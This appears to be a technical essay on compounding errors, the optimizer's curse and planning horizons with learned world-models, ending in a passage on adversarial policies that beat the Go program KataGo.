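# Which parts of a world-model are reliable enough to support long chains of optimization

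## What it means to reason or search a long way with an imperfect model

A world-model is whatever an agent uses to predict what follows from a situation, an action or an assumption. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine, and the model may be a neural network, a physical theory or a loose set of beliefs. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the outside world in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea from Craik into AI research, where people still disagree about what it covers. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts as a world model any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or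 decisions, and allows that different models may represent different parts of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a narrower definition so that they can prove theorems about it. Their world model estimates the probability of each way the environment can change after an action, to within a fixed error of the true probability.

No sizable world-model is exact throughout. People and machines still use them to plan and reason, sometimes through thousands of steps, and how well they do depends a good deal on which part of the model those steps use.

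Suppose a traveller wants to cross an unfamiliar country with an exact map of its roads and railways and a timetable that is mostly guesswork. The map and the timetable are components of one world-model, which means the traveller can judge the reliability of each separately. Search means generating many candidate routes inside the model, comparing them and keeping the best. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines search in much the same way. The chain length of a plan is the number of dependent steps between what the traveller knows now and the conclusion. Chains that rely only on the map can be very long, because if every junction is right, a route through four hundred junctions is as sound as a route through four. On the timetable, each connection depends on having caught the one before,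 so after three or four changes the predicted time of arrival is of little use. The horizon is the chain length at which the result stops being reliable enough for a stated purpose. It depends on the purpose as well as the model, so it is shorter for a traveller with a flight to catch than for one who only wants to arrive by nightfall.

Ordinary success may not show whether a map is exact. Researchers at Harvard and MIT found that a language model could give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan, yet its performance collapsed when they blocked 1% of the streets at random. Quanta Magazine attributes this to the model having a patchwork of conflicting guesses about individual corners instead of a consistent street plan, which would have let it reroute.

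A theorem by Richens and colleagues gives one reason to expect gaps of this sort. If an agent can achieve any goal made of up to n subgoals in sequence, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent, then its choices alone are enough to estimate the probability P of each transition in its environment, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). Longer goals shrink the error, so an agent that succeeds at them must have learned a more accurate model. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for a transition of probability 50%, and about 1.4 points for a transition of probability 1%, so the model could give the rare transition a probability of zero. The proof covers only finite environments that the agent observes completely, and Richens and colleagues expect real environments to be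 harder.

### How errors compound

The simplest account of a long chain treats every step as either right or wrong. If each step is right with probability p, the steps are independent and nothing repairs a mistake, then the whole chain is right after n steps with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to a desired success rate s and solving for n gives the longest chain that meets it:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

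*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to relate a language model's accuracy on a single step to the length of task it can finish. A chain of about 69 steps has even odds of being entirely right if the model is 99% accurate on each step, and raising that accuracy to 99.9% extends the chain to about 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
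| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

For accuracies near 100%, the even-odds length is roughly 0.7 divided by the error rate, so cutting errors tenfold makes that length ten times greater. Sinha and colleagues point out that an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, yet it lets the model complete chains ten times as long. The formula also shows how much the reliability of two components of one model can differ. A component with an even-odds length of a million steps errs about once in 1.4 million steps, while one with an even-odds length of three steps errs about once in five.

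The table's last column matters to anyone who wants to act on the result. Even odds are a lenient standard, suited to a plan the traveller can abandon. If each step is 99% accurate, requiring a 99% chance that the whole chain succeeds reduces its usable length from 69 steps to one.

These results depend on three assumptions, and the answer can change a lot if any of them fails. The independence assumption is the most relevant to a patchwork model. Suppose half of all chains run through a part of the model that never errs, and the other half through a part with 98% accuracy. The average is still 99%, but 62% of the chains are intact after 69 steps, compared with 50% under the formula. After 693 steps, about half are intact, compared with one in a thousand under the formula. An average accuracy can therefore hide the difference between a part that is reliable for chains of any length and one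 that is unreliable past a few dozen steps.

Constant accuracy is doubtful too, because the language models that Sinha and colleagues tested became less accurate as a task went on. The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected, so one slip ruins everything after it. That is too pessimistic when an agent can recover, as a traveller who misses a bus can by looking up the next one. Suppose a checker, meaning a procedure that tests a step without relying on the process that produced it, catches nine errors in ten, and the agent then redoes those steps correctly. This raises an accuracy of 99% to an effective 99.9%, and the even-odds length from 69 steps to 693. Reliability over a long chain therefore depends partly on what surrounds the model.

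Many errors vary in size, whereas p^n treats each step as either right or wrong. If the traveller's time estimates for each leg are off by about two minutes, in random directions and independently of one another, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error after 25 legs is ten minutes (two times the square root of 25). If every estimate is two minutes too short, the errors add up to fifty minutes. In chaotic systems such as the weather, each step multiplies the existing error, so it grows exponentially.

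### The optimizer's curse

Compounding concerns a single chain. Search adds a separate problem, which arises even if every option is only one step away.

Suppose the traveller estimates the value of many routes, and each estimate is noisy but right on average. If the traveller picks the route with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high, because a route can rank first either by being good or by being overestimated, and choosing the highest estimate favours both. James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid is often the one that most underestimated the cost.

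Their basic example has three options with a true value of exactly zero, and estimates with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser is disappointed by that much on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints their figures for larger numbers of options, where the average disappointment is 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten. The methods in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000. The disappointment grows slowly, reaching only about 6.4 standard deviations at ten billion options.

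Ben-Haim sets out the general proof as follows. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so the overestimate of A is at least as large as the error in B's estimate. That error averages zero because nobody chose B for its estimate, so A's overestimate averages zero or more.

Options with equal true values are the worst case, because luck alone decides which one wins. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give revised figures for three options whose true values differ, with the distance between them measured in standard deviations of the error. At a distance of one, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and should expect a disappointment of 0.54. At a distance of three, the chooser finds it 98% of the time and should expect a disappointment of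 0.07. The original article reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported.

Errors that the options share do much less damage. In another of their examples, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser will pick an option with a high estimate. If the two estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen one is too high half the time and too low half the time, so its error averages zero. A timetable that understates every journey time by ten minutes will make the traveller late, but it won't change which route looks fastest.

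### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat an estimate as evidence about the value of an option and combine it with a prior, meaning what the chooser would have expected before making the estimate. When values and errors are both normally distributed, the result is a weighted average:

revised estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean, where w = (spread of true values)² / ((spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²)

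"Spread" here means standard deviation. Suppose 100 options have true values with a spread of one around zero, and their estimates have errors with the same spread. The best-looking option has an average estimate of about 3.5. The weight w is one half, so the revised estimate is about 1.8, which is also the average true value of options chosen this way, so there is no disappointment on average. If the true values have no spread, as in the example with three options, w is zero and every revised estimate equals the prior mean, so the estimates give no basis for choosing.

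Shrinking all estimates by the same factor doesn't change their order, so it lowers the chooser's expectations without changing the choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, points out that the curse lies in the forecast and need not involve a bad decision. The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others, because the noisier ones shrink more. Suppose routes typically take about ten minutes more or less than the usual one. Route A is estimated to save 10 minutes, with an error of about 5, and route B 16 minutes, with an error of about 15. Multiplying each estimate by its weight, 0.8 for A and 0.31 for B, gives revised savings of 8 minutes for A and 5 for B, which puts A ahead. A search that ranks routes by raw estimates will tend to favor those that rely on the part of the model backed by the least evidence, because the largest errors are there.

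The formula depends on a prior that may be hard to justify, because it needs the spread of the true values and the spread of the errors, and the chooser has seen neither. Ben-Haim asks of such probability distributions, "Where do you get these pdf's?" Commenters on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that explains the Bayesian remedy, raised the same doubt, and one suspected that the method only produces new estimates with the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant trace the difficulty to an assumption they call realizability, that the true state of the world is among the hypotheses to which the prior gives meaningful weight. They write that without it, probabilities may be badly calibrated and estimates of an average arbitrarily wrong. They also doubt that any prior can account for the flaws of a proposal that a search has optimized to look good under that same prior. This concern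 is greatest for proxy scores, which are learned or measured substitutes for the actual goal and may track it well in ordinary cases but fail in extreme ones.

Ben-Haim's alternative does not need the prior. The planner sets the least acceptable outcome, then chooses the option that could absorb the largest error and still achieve it. In the simplest version, an option's score is its estimate minus the requirement, divided by the size of its error. A traveller who only needs to match the usual route should take A, which scores 2.0 against 1.1 for B. One who must save at least 9 minutes should take B, which scores 0.47 against 0.2 for A, because A's estimated saving is barely above 9 minutes. The planner must still judge how the error sizes compare, so the method removes only part of the problem.

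In some settings a rough prior is enough. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tested a correction of this kind in simulations and on real experiments at Meta. It reduced bias better than existing methods, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. A company that runs many experiments can presumably learn from its past results how much true effects vary, but someone planning a first expedition has no past results to learn from. The best correction also depends on the decision-maker's aim. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows this for three aims, one of which is to minimize regret over the choice.

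### Calibration, on average and after selection

A model that attaches a confidence to each prediction might seem to avoid these problems, provided the confidence is accurate. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely the confidence matches the frequency of being right. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* defines a person as calibrated at a given percentage if that share of the claims they hold with that confidence are true. If the traveller rates each of 1,000 connections as 90% likely to hold, and 900 do, the traveller is calibrated at 90%.

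But those 1,000 connections may be of different kinds. Suppose 900 are daytime connections, which hold 96% of the time, and 100 are the last service of the evening, which hold 36% of the time. Then 864 plus 36, or 900 in all, will hold, and the traveller's 90% estimate is perfectly calibrated. But when the traveller searches for the fastest route, the winner uses three evening services, because the guessed timetable gives them short waits and quick journeys. The traveller computes the route's chance of success as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. The real chance is 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36, which is under 5%.

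The traveller's overall record would not show this, because it averages over all connections. The search selected disproportionately from the group where the model was overconfident, because overconfidence made that group look good.

A passage from the 2006 paper, which a reader quotes under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, points out that the estimates in the basic example are unbiased given the true values, but the chooser knows only the estimates. The chooser therefore needs a figure that equals the average true value given all the estimates. Selecting an option based on those estimates doesn't bias such a figure, which is why shrinkage with a correct prior works. Similarly, stated confidence needs to be calibrated within every group of options that the search can single out. This is far more demanding than overall calibration and harder to test, because the groups that a strong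 search finds may hardly appear in the data used to measure calibration.

### Long search and wide search

Searching "far" can mean a long search, which follows chains of many dependent steps, or a wide search, which compares many candidates that may each be only a step or two away. Long search fails because errors accumulate along the chain, and wide search fails because it selects candidates whose value the model overestimates.

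The two kinds of failure grow at very different rates. At 99% accuracy per step, going from 69 steps to 690 lowers the chance of success from one half to one in a thousand. Going from 10 options to 1,000 only roughly doubles the overestimate, from 1.5 standard deviations to 3.2. That is tolerable if the errors are small compared with the real differences among the options, but if they are large, most of the winner's apparent advantage is noise even with 10 options.

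Wide searches and long chains are also vulnerable to different errors. An error shared by all options barely affects a wide search, but an error shared by all steps is the worst kind for a long chain, because it accumulates without cancelling (fifty minutes in the earlier example, against ten for independent errors). Independent errors partly cancel along a chain of quantities, but they bias a wide search, which tends to select options that the model overestimates. A component of the model can therefore be safe for one use and unsafe for the other, and a repair that works for one can fail for the other. A fresh, independent estimate of the winning option removes the bias of a wide search, because the search didn't use that estimate to choose the option. Rerunning a long chain through the same model repeats the model's built-in mistakes.

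Goals have a similar pair of dimensions, depth and width. Richens and colleagues use depth for the number of subgoals that an agent must reach in sequence. Width is the number of alternative goals when reaching any one of them will do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their theorem and needs only goals of width two, provided they are deep. On these results, an agent needs an accurate model mainly for goals with long sequences of subgoals.

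Most real planning involves both many steps and many options, so the problems of each combine. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* describes a decision tree in which chance first determines a situation and the decision-maker then picks the better-looking of two actions. Even if each pick is sensible, averaging the estimates of all the picks to value the whole tree gives a figure that is systematically too high. Overestimates also add up when choices are made in sequence. Suppose a journey has ten stages with ten equally good options at each, which makes ten billion possible plans, and every option's estimate has an independent error of standard deviation one. The best-looking plan takes the best-looking option at each stage, so its estimate is too high by ten times 1.54, or about 15, on average. (Ten billion plans with unrelated errors of the same total size would give about 20, but these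 plans have stages in common, so their errors overlap.) Each added stage raises the overestimate by another 1.54 and adds a step at which the plan can fail.

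## How far a planner should look ahead with a learned simulator

If every added stage makes a plan less reliable, a planner may do better by looking less far ahead than its goal requires. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, have examined this trade-off for agents that use data to estimate how their world works and then plan with that estimate.

A learned simulator is a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A state is whatever in the present situation affects what happens next, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. An action is anything the agent can do in a given state, and each step gives the agent a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Planning means finding a policy that earns a lot of reward in the simulator, in the hope that it will also do so in the real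 environment.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters. The weights over all steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, and researchers commonly treat this sum as the planning horizon in steps. The problem is to choose a horizon that matches how far ahead the simulator's predictions stay reliable.

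### Why more data justifies a longer horizon

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives the clearest analysis. It separates two discount factors that people usually treat as one. The evaluation discount factor is part of the problem and determines how good a policy really is. The agent uses the planning discount factor, which can be set lower, to compute a policy in its estimated model. It treats that model as exact, an approach called certainty-equivalence planning. The planning loss is the difference in real-world value between the best possible policy and the agent's policy, measured with the evaluation discount factor at the starting state where the difference is largest.

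With an exact model, a shorter horizon can only save computing time, but with an estimated one it can also give a better policy, because fewer policies could look optimal. Suppose the agent knows the rewards but not how actions lead from state to state. At γ = 0 this ignorance is harmless because, barring ties, the only policy that can be optimal is the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state.

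Raising γ never removes a policy from the set of those that could be optimal in some world. Jiang and colleagues prove this by slowing the world down. For example, if a policy is optimal in one world for a planner with γ = 0.5, it is also optimal for a planner with γ = 0.9 in a version of that world changed to have an 8-in-9 chance of staying in the same state at each step. This is because the second planner ranks policies in the slower world exactly as the first ranks them in the original.

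As the discount factor γ approaches 1, almost any policy can be optimal under some set of transitions. Suppose a state with the highest available reward and another with a lower reward are both traps that the agent can never leave. If a given policy's actions always lead to the high-reward trap and all other actions lead to the low-reward one, that policy is optimal when γ is close enough to 1, whatever actions it prescribes outside the traps. With S states and A actions there are A^S policies, and at least A^(S−2) of them can be made optimal this way. For 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024. A far-sighted planner's choice therefore depends heavily on its estimated transitions, and errors in them can make many more policies look optimal than they could for a short-sighted planner. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits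 the noise in its data.

Their theorem puts a ceiling on the planning loss. Write H for the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), H\* for the evaluation horizon, R for the largest possible reward, N for the number of policies that could look optimal, and n for the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ R × (H\* − H) + 2R × H² × √( ln(2 × S × A × N / δ) / (2n) )

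The part R × (H\* − H) is the loss from planning over too short a horizon. It falls to zero as the planning discount factor rises to the evaluation discount factor, and more data does not reduce it. The rest is the loss from planning in an estimated model. It rises with the discount factor, through both H² and N, and falls in proportion to 1/√n as the sample grows. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies H² by 100, so the agent would need at least 10,000 times as much data to keep this part from growing. Because a higher discount factor shrinks the first part and increases the second, an intermediate horizon will often be best, and the best horizon lengthens as data accumulate.

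The formula is much too loose for choosing a planning horizon. For example, with 10 states, 2 actions, rewards of at most 1 and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. With ten observations of each action in each state and δ at 5%, the formula's upper bound on the loss is still above 100 at every planning horizon. The evidence that the effect is large enough to matter comes from the experiments.

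Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action led to one of five randomly chosen states. For each world, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories). Each trajectory was ten steps of random actions from a random start. Five trajectories give an average of 2.5 observations of each action in each state, and fifty give 25. They estimated rewards and transitions from each data set, planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and evaluated the resulting policies in the true world with a discount factor of 0.99.

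In a typical world, the loss was lowest at an intermediate discount factor and rose on either side. The best discount factor increased with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every world. But its average stayed below 0.65, which gives a planning horizon of under three steps in a problem where rewards count across a hundred steps.

Outside an experiment, an agent can't check its policies against the true world, so Jiang and colleagues tried choosing the discount factor by cross-validation, a standard way of tuning statistical models. The agent splits its data into three parts, plans in a model built from two of them with each candidate discount factor, and scores the resulting policies in a model built from the third. It then repeats this with the parts rotated. Cross-validation came close to the best fixed discount factor at every sample size, though no single factor did well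 at all of them. However, a small held-out sample gives a biased estimate of a policy's value and can make short-sighted policies look better than they are.

The same pattern appeared when the model was exact but the planner sampled only a limited number of trajectories from it. In the benchmark problem RockSample, a tree-search program simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories before each move. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward in all three cases, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories.

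### How the structure of the problem changes the best horizon

Short horizons probably work well in random worlds. When each action can lead to half of all the states, the agent is never far from any state, so it loses little by ignoring the distant future. The loss can be larger in other worlds. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns agents that learn from a fixed set of data, gives a counterexample in which a policy is optimal over a shortened horizon but arbitrarily bad under the true objective. This is possible because the counterexample puts no limit on the size of a reward. The 2015 theorem avoids this result only by capping rewards at R.

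Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, ask which features of a world make a short horizon safe. In a finite world, the optimal policy stops changing once the discount factor passes some threshold. Planning beyond that threshold has no benefit, and with an estimated model it increases the effect of model errors. Below the threshold, how much a short horizon hurts performance depends on two quantities. Action variation is the largest difference that the choice of action can make to the probabilities of the next state. Value variation is the difference in value between the best and worst states for an agent that acts optimally.

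If actions don't influence which state comes next, the agent can always take the highest immediate reward without losing anything. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose present suggestions don't affect the outcome of later ones. Their upper bound on planning loss shrinks as either kind of variation shrinks, and it was tighter than the 2015 bound in most of the random worlds they sampled. Calculating it requires the true model, which the agent doesn't have, so they offer it as a guide to judgment.

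Lefebvre and Durand also argue that an agent with a poor view of its situation should often look less far ahead. In 10,000 random worlds of ten states, they merged states so that the agent could tell apart only eight, six, four, two or one of them. The threshold tended to fall as the agent's view got worse, and an agent that couldn't tell any states apart did just as well looking only one step ahead. In a second experiment, agents learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The longest horizon was best when the sensors were exact, but a shorter one could do better with moderate noise, and no horizon worked with heavy noise. These agents learned their policies directly, without a simulator, so the pole experiment is weak evidence about planning in a learned model. They add that a few states can make the threshold for a whole world very high, which limits how much any single horizon can achieve.

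### Why one-step accuracy is a poor guide

In the random worlds, all the error came from scarce data. Many learned simulators would still make errors with unlimited data, because no setting of their parameters would reproduce the world exactly. People usually train these simulators to predict one step ahead from states in the recorded data. In planning, only the first prediction starts from a real state. Each later one starts from the simulator's previous output, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

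*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) uses a small video game to show how severe this problem can be. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit adds 10, and a hit in line with the target's bullseye adds another 10. The bullseyes slide back and forth. The simulator predicts each pixel of the next image from the current image alone, so it cannot determine which way a bullseye is moving when the bullseye is in the middle of its target. It can predict everything else perfectly.

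The simulator with the lowest possible one-step error was useless for planning, even though a player can score well without aiming for bullseyes. When it misplaced a bullseye, it produced an image that the real game never shows. Given that image as input, it made further errors around the bullseye, and within a few steps whole targets disappeared. Another simulator of the same type made the same mistakes on real images, so a test of one-step accuracy can't tell the two apart. But its errors stayed small because it gave sensible predictions when its input was already wrong.

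Talvitie's remedy is to train the simulator on its own outputs. The simulator and the real game run side by side with the same actions, and the simulator learns to predict the game's next real state even when its own current state is wrong. Talvitie proves that if the world is deterministic and the simulated policy chooses its actions without looking at the state, the error on this task gives a tighter bound on the error in the policy's predicted value than one-step error does. In the game with moving bullseyes, this training led to good play while the standard methods failed. When the bullseyes stood still, so that a perfect simulator was possible, standard training did better.

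The method can also penalize correct predictions when outcomes are random. Suppose a coin lands heads in the real world and tails in a perfect simulator. The simulator correctly predicts that its coin will go on showing tails, but training counts this as an error. Performance also first improved and then collapsed when a single simulator handled every step and trained on long runs of its own output. Training it to correct large errors taught it new ones, such as that targets can appear from nowhere. Using a separate model for each step prevented this but required learning many models.

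*Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates the error that each step adds from what later steps do to it. In its formula, the total error after a step is the previous error, transformed by the simulator, plus a new error (and a correction when the simulator is nonlinear). Suppose one simulator adds an error of 1 at every step and enlarges the existing error by 20%. After 20 steps, its error is about 187. A second simulator that adds an error of 2 at every step but doesn't enlarge the existing error reaches only 40. The second simulator's error is therefore twice as large after one step but less than a quarter as large after 20.

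Zhang and colleagues built a simulator on this principle for planning from camera images. Like many current simulators, it predicts a compressed numerical description of the next image instead of the image itself. The prediction is a linear function of the current description plus a constant. The action sets the coefficients, so how much an error grows depends only on the actions taken. They compared it with LeWorldModel, a published nonlinear simulator, on four simulated tasks. The new simulator's one-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times as large as LeWorldModel's, yet planning with it succeeded in 92.7% of trials on average, compared with 82.7% for LeWorldModel.

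Most of that gain came from a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, where success rose from 67.3% to 94.0%. On a pushing task the difference was under one percentage point, well within the noise. On the cube task, Zhang and colleagues also counted failures in which the plan's predicted cost rose more than fivefold once the simulator received an image of the actual result. These failures, where the plan had looked good only inside the simulator, made up 23.3% of trials with LeWorldModel and 2.0% with the linear simulator.

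Slower error growth may explain part of the improvement in planning, but it can't explain all of it. On the pushing task, LeWorldModel's error grew about 13-fold over twenty steps, while the linear simulator's grew about sixfold. But on the cube task, where planning improved most, the two had similar errors over much of the range. Training each simulator on its own outputs raised the linear simulator's average success from 84.4% to 92.7% but lowered LeWorldModel's from 82.7% to 77.8%, so whether this training helps depends on the kind of simulator.

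Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel on a task in which an agent moves between two rooms, and compared three trained versions whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. For goals 25 frames away, the more accurate versions succeeded more often, with rates of 94%, 84% and 78% from most to least accurate. For goals 100 frames away, the least accurate version did best. The rates in the same order were 26%, 14% and 80%, and the two most accurate versions ended up farther from the goal, on average, than an agent acting at random. This is weak evidence on its own, since it covers one task and one training run per setting, and the number of past frames that a version receives might explain the reversal.

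### Short imagined runs from real states

Lowering the discount factor makes the agent ignore distant rewards. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to keep those rewards while using a simulator for only a few steps at a time. The agent first gathers experience in the real environment and trains several neural networks on it as simulators. It then picks states at random from its real experience and simulates k steps from each under its current policy, choosing one of the networks at random for every step. It uses the simulated steps to improve both the policy and an estimate of each action's long-run value, then returns to the real environment for more data. Because the value estimate covers what happens after a simulated run ends, even one-step runs can help train the agent for a task that lasts a thousand steps.

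They also derived a guarantee that the real return, meaning the total discounted reward, is at least the simulated return minus a penalty. For simulated runs that cover the whole task, the penalty grows with the square of the horizon. For short runs that branch from real states, it can be written as

penalty = 2R × H × (H × γ^k × policy change + k × model error)

Policy change measures how far the current policy differs from the one that collected the data, and model error measures how far off the simulator's predictions are in the states that the current policy visits. Both are differences between probability distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Longer runs reduce the old policy's influence, but each step adds model error. After k steps, one more is worth simulating as long as γ^k × policy change exceeds the model error. With γ = 0.99 and a policy change of 0.10, runs should last 69 steps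 if the model error is 0.05 and 11 steps if it is 0.09. If the error is above 0.10, the agent should not use the simulator.

The agent can't know its model's error in states the new policy hasn't visited. Janner and colleagues first assumed a worst-case error equal to the error on existing data plus twice the change in policy. Under that assumption, each simulated step loses at least twice as much as it can gain, so the best run length is always zero. They then measured how the error grew as a policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error grew more slowly when the simulator had trained on more data. With this measured growth in place of the worst case, short runs can be worthwhile. The argument for using the simulator therefore depends on measurements of how well it generalizes, which are not part of the theory.

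On simulated robots, the method learned much faster than methods without a simulator and reached about the same final performance. A four-legged robot did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading simulator-free method did after 3 million. For a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the simulated runs from 1 step to 15 during training, though a fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps were still reasonably accurate but gave worse policies, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. The hopping policy's simulated returns closely tracked its real ones, which suggests it had not learned to exploit the simulator's errors. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends the method by varying the length of each run with the simulator's uncertainty.

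Another way to shorten the chain is to make each step cover more time. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared two simulators trained on recordings of robots. One needed up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead, and the other needed only one. The single-step prediction was more accurate from 1.5 seconds onward. Such methods reduce compounding error, but Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) still list it among the field's persistent challenges in their survey *World Models*, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no existing remedy eliminates it.

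### When extra planning makes the outcome worse

A planner can also use more computation to improve a plan without making the plan longer. *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) tested this on a simulated task in which a pusher must slide a block into a target position. The planner used LeWorldModel or a close variant. It repeatedly adjusted its plan to reduce the distance between the predicted end state and the goal, measured in the model's internal representation, and kept the plan with the shortest distance among those it had scored.

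Chen tested the planner on eight scenes with each of two simulators, for 16 cases. Each case replayed the same first ten commands, then gave the planner 4, 8 or 12 updates for its next decision and 8 for every later one, so only the number of updates for that one decision varied. The planner completed the task in 9 of the 16 cases with 4 updates, 8 cases with 8 updates and 7 cases with 12. No case that failed with fewer updates succeeded with more.

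In both cases where the outcome changed, more updates lowered the plan's predicted cost but led the planner to fail the task. With one simulator, going from 4 to 8 updates cut the predicted cost from 19.68 to 10.29. The planner had completed the task at command 25 with 4 updates, but with 8 it had not finished by the limit of 50. With the other simulator, going from 8 to 12 updates cut the predicted cost from 21.69 to 7.55, and the planner again failed a task it had previously completed. Both failures occurred in the same scene, and the number of updates did not affect success in the other seven. The experiment therefore shows that this failure can happen but does not measure how often.

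It doesn't identify the cause either. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, but Chen lists other possible causes, including a distance measure that doesn't reflect real progress and later decisions that spoiled a sound plan. In a separate comparison on 16 other scenes, Chen's planner completed 8 tasks, while another, LePlanner, completed all 16 with the same simulator and about a tenth of the planning time. LePlanner's training discourages actions that the data don't support and favours plans that reach the goal and stay there. The two planners also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered, but the simulator's errors evidently didn't make any of the 16 tasks impossible.

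## Searching hard against an approximate score: Go, drug screening and reward models

Chen's planner relied on two approximations, a learned simulator and a learned measure of distance to the goal, and its failures could have come from either. In some searches, only the score is approximate. A Go program can compute the exact position that any sequence of moves leads to, a chemical supplier can list billions of molecules that chemists could make to order, and a language model can write a thousand answers to the same question. Picking the best candidates is harder, because the score only approximates what the searcher wants.

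### Exact rules and an estimated winner

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player removes a group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so no program can follow every line of play to its end. Programs modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero stop partway and estimate who is winning.

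Their neural network has two outputs. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. It starts from the current position and moves down the tree of positions examined so far, favouring moves that have led to high values and moves to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the average value of every position on the path. Each pass is a visit, and after a set number of visits the program plays the move it has visited most. The network learns from games the program plays against itself. The policy learns to imitate the moves the search chose, and the value learns to predict who won.

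The rules and the value estimate are separate parts of the Go program's world-model, and the rules are far more reliable. The search can follow a hundred moves without misplacing a stone, but nearly every line it examines ends in a value estimate from the same network.

### A weak opponent that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for positions where this estimate is badly wrong in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent much as KataGo was trained, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, the opponent used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, without access to the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

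The first opponent Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. After a simple rule stopped KataGo from passing early, the opponent lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole ring. It otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

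Against KataGo without search, this opponent won every game. It won 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% at 1 million visits and 72% at 10 million, where each move takes KataGo more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so either could be off by ten points or more, but more search clearly lowers the opponent's win rate.

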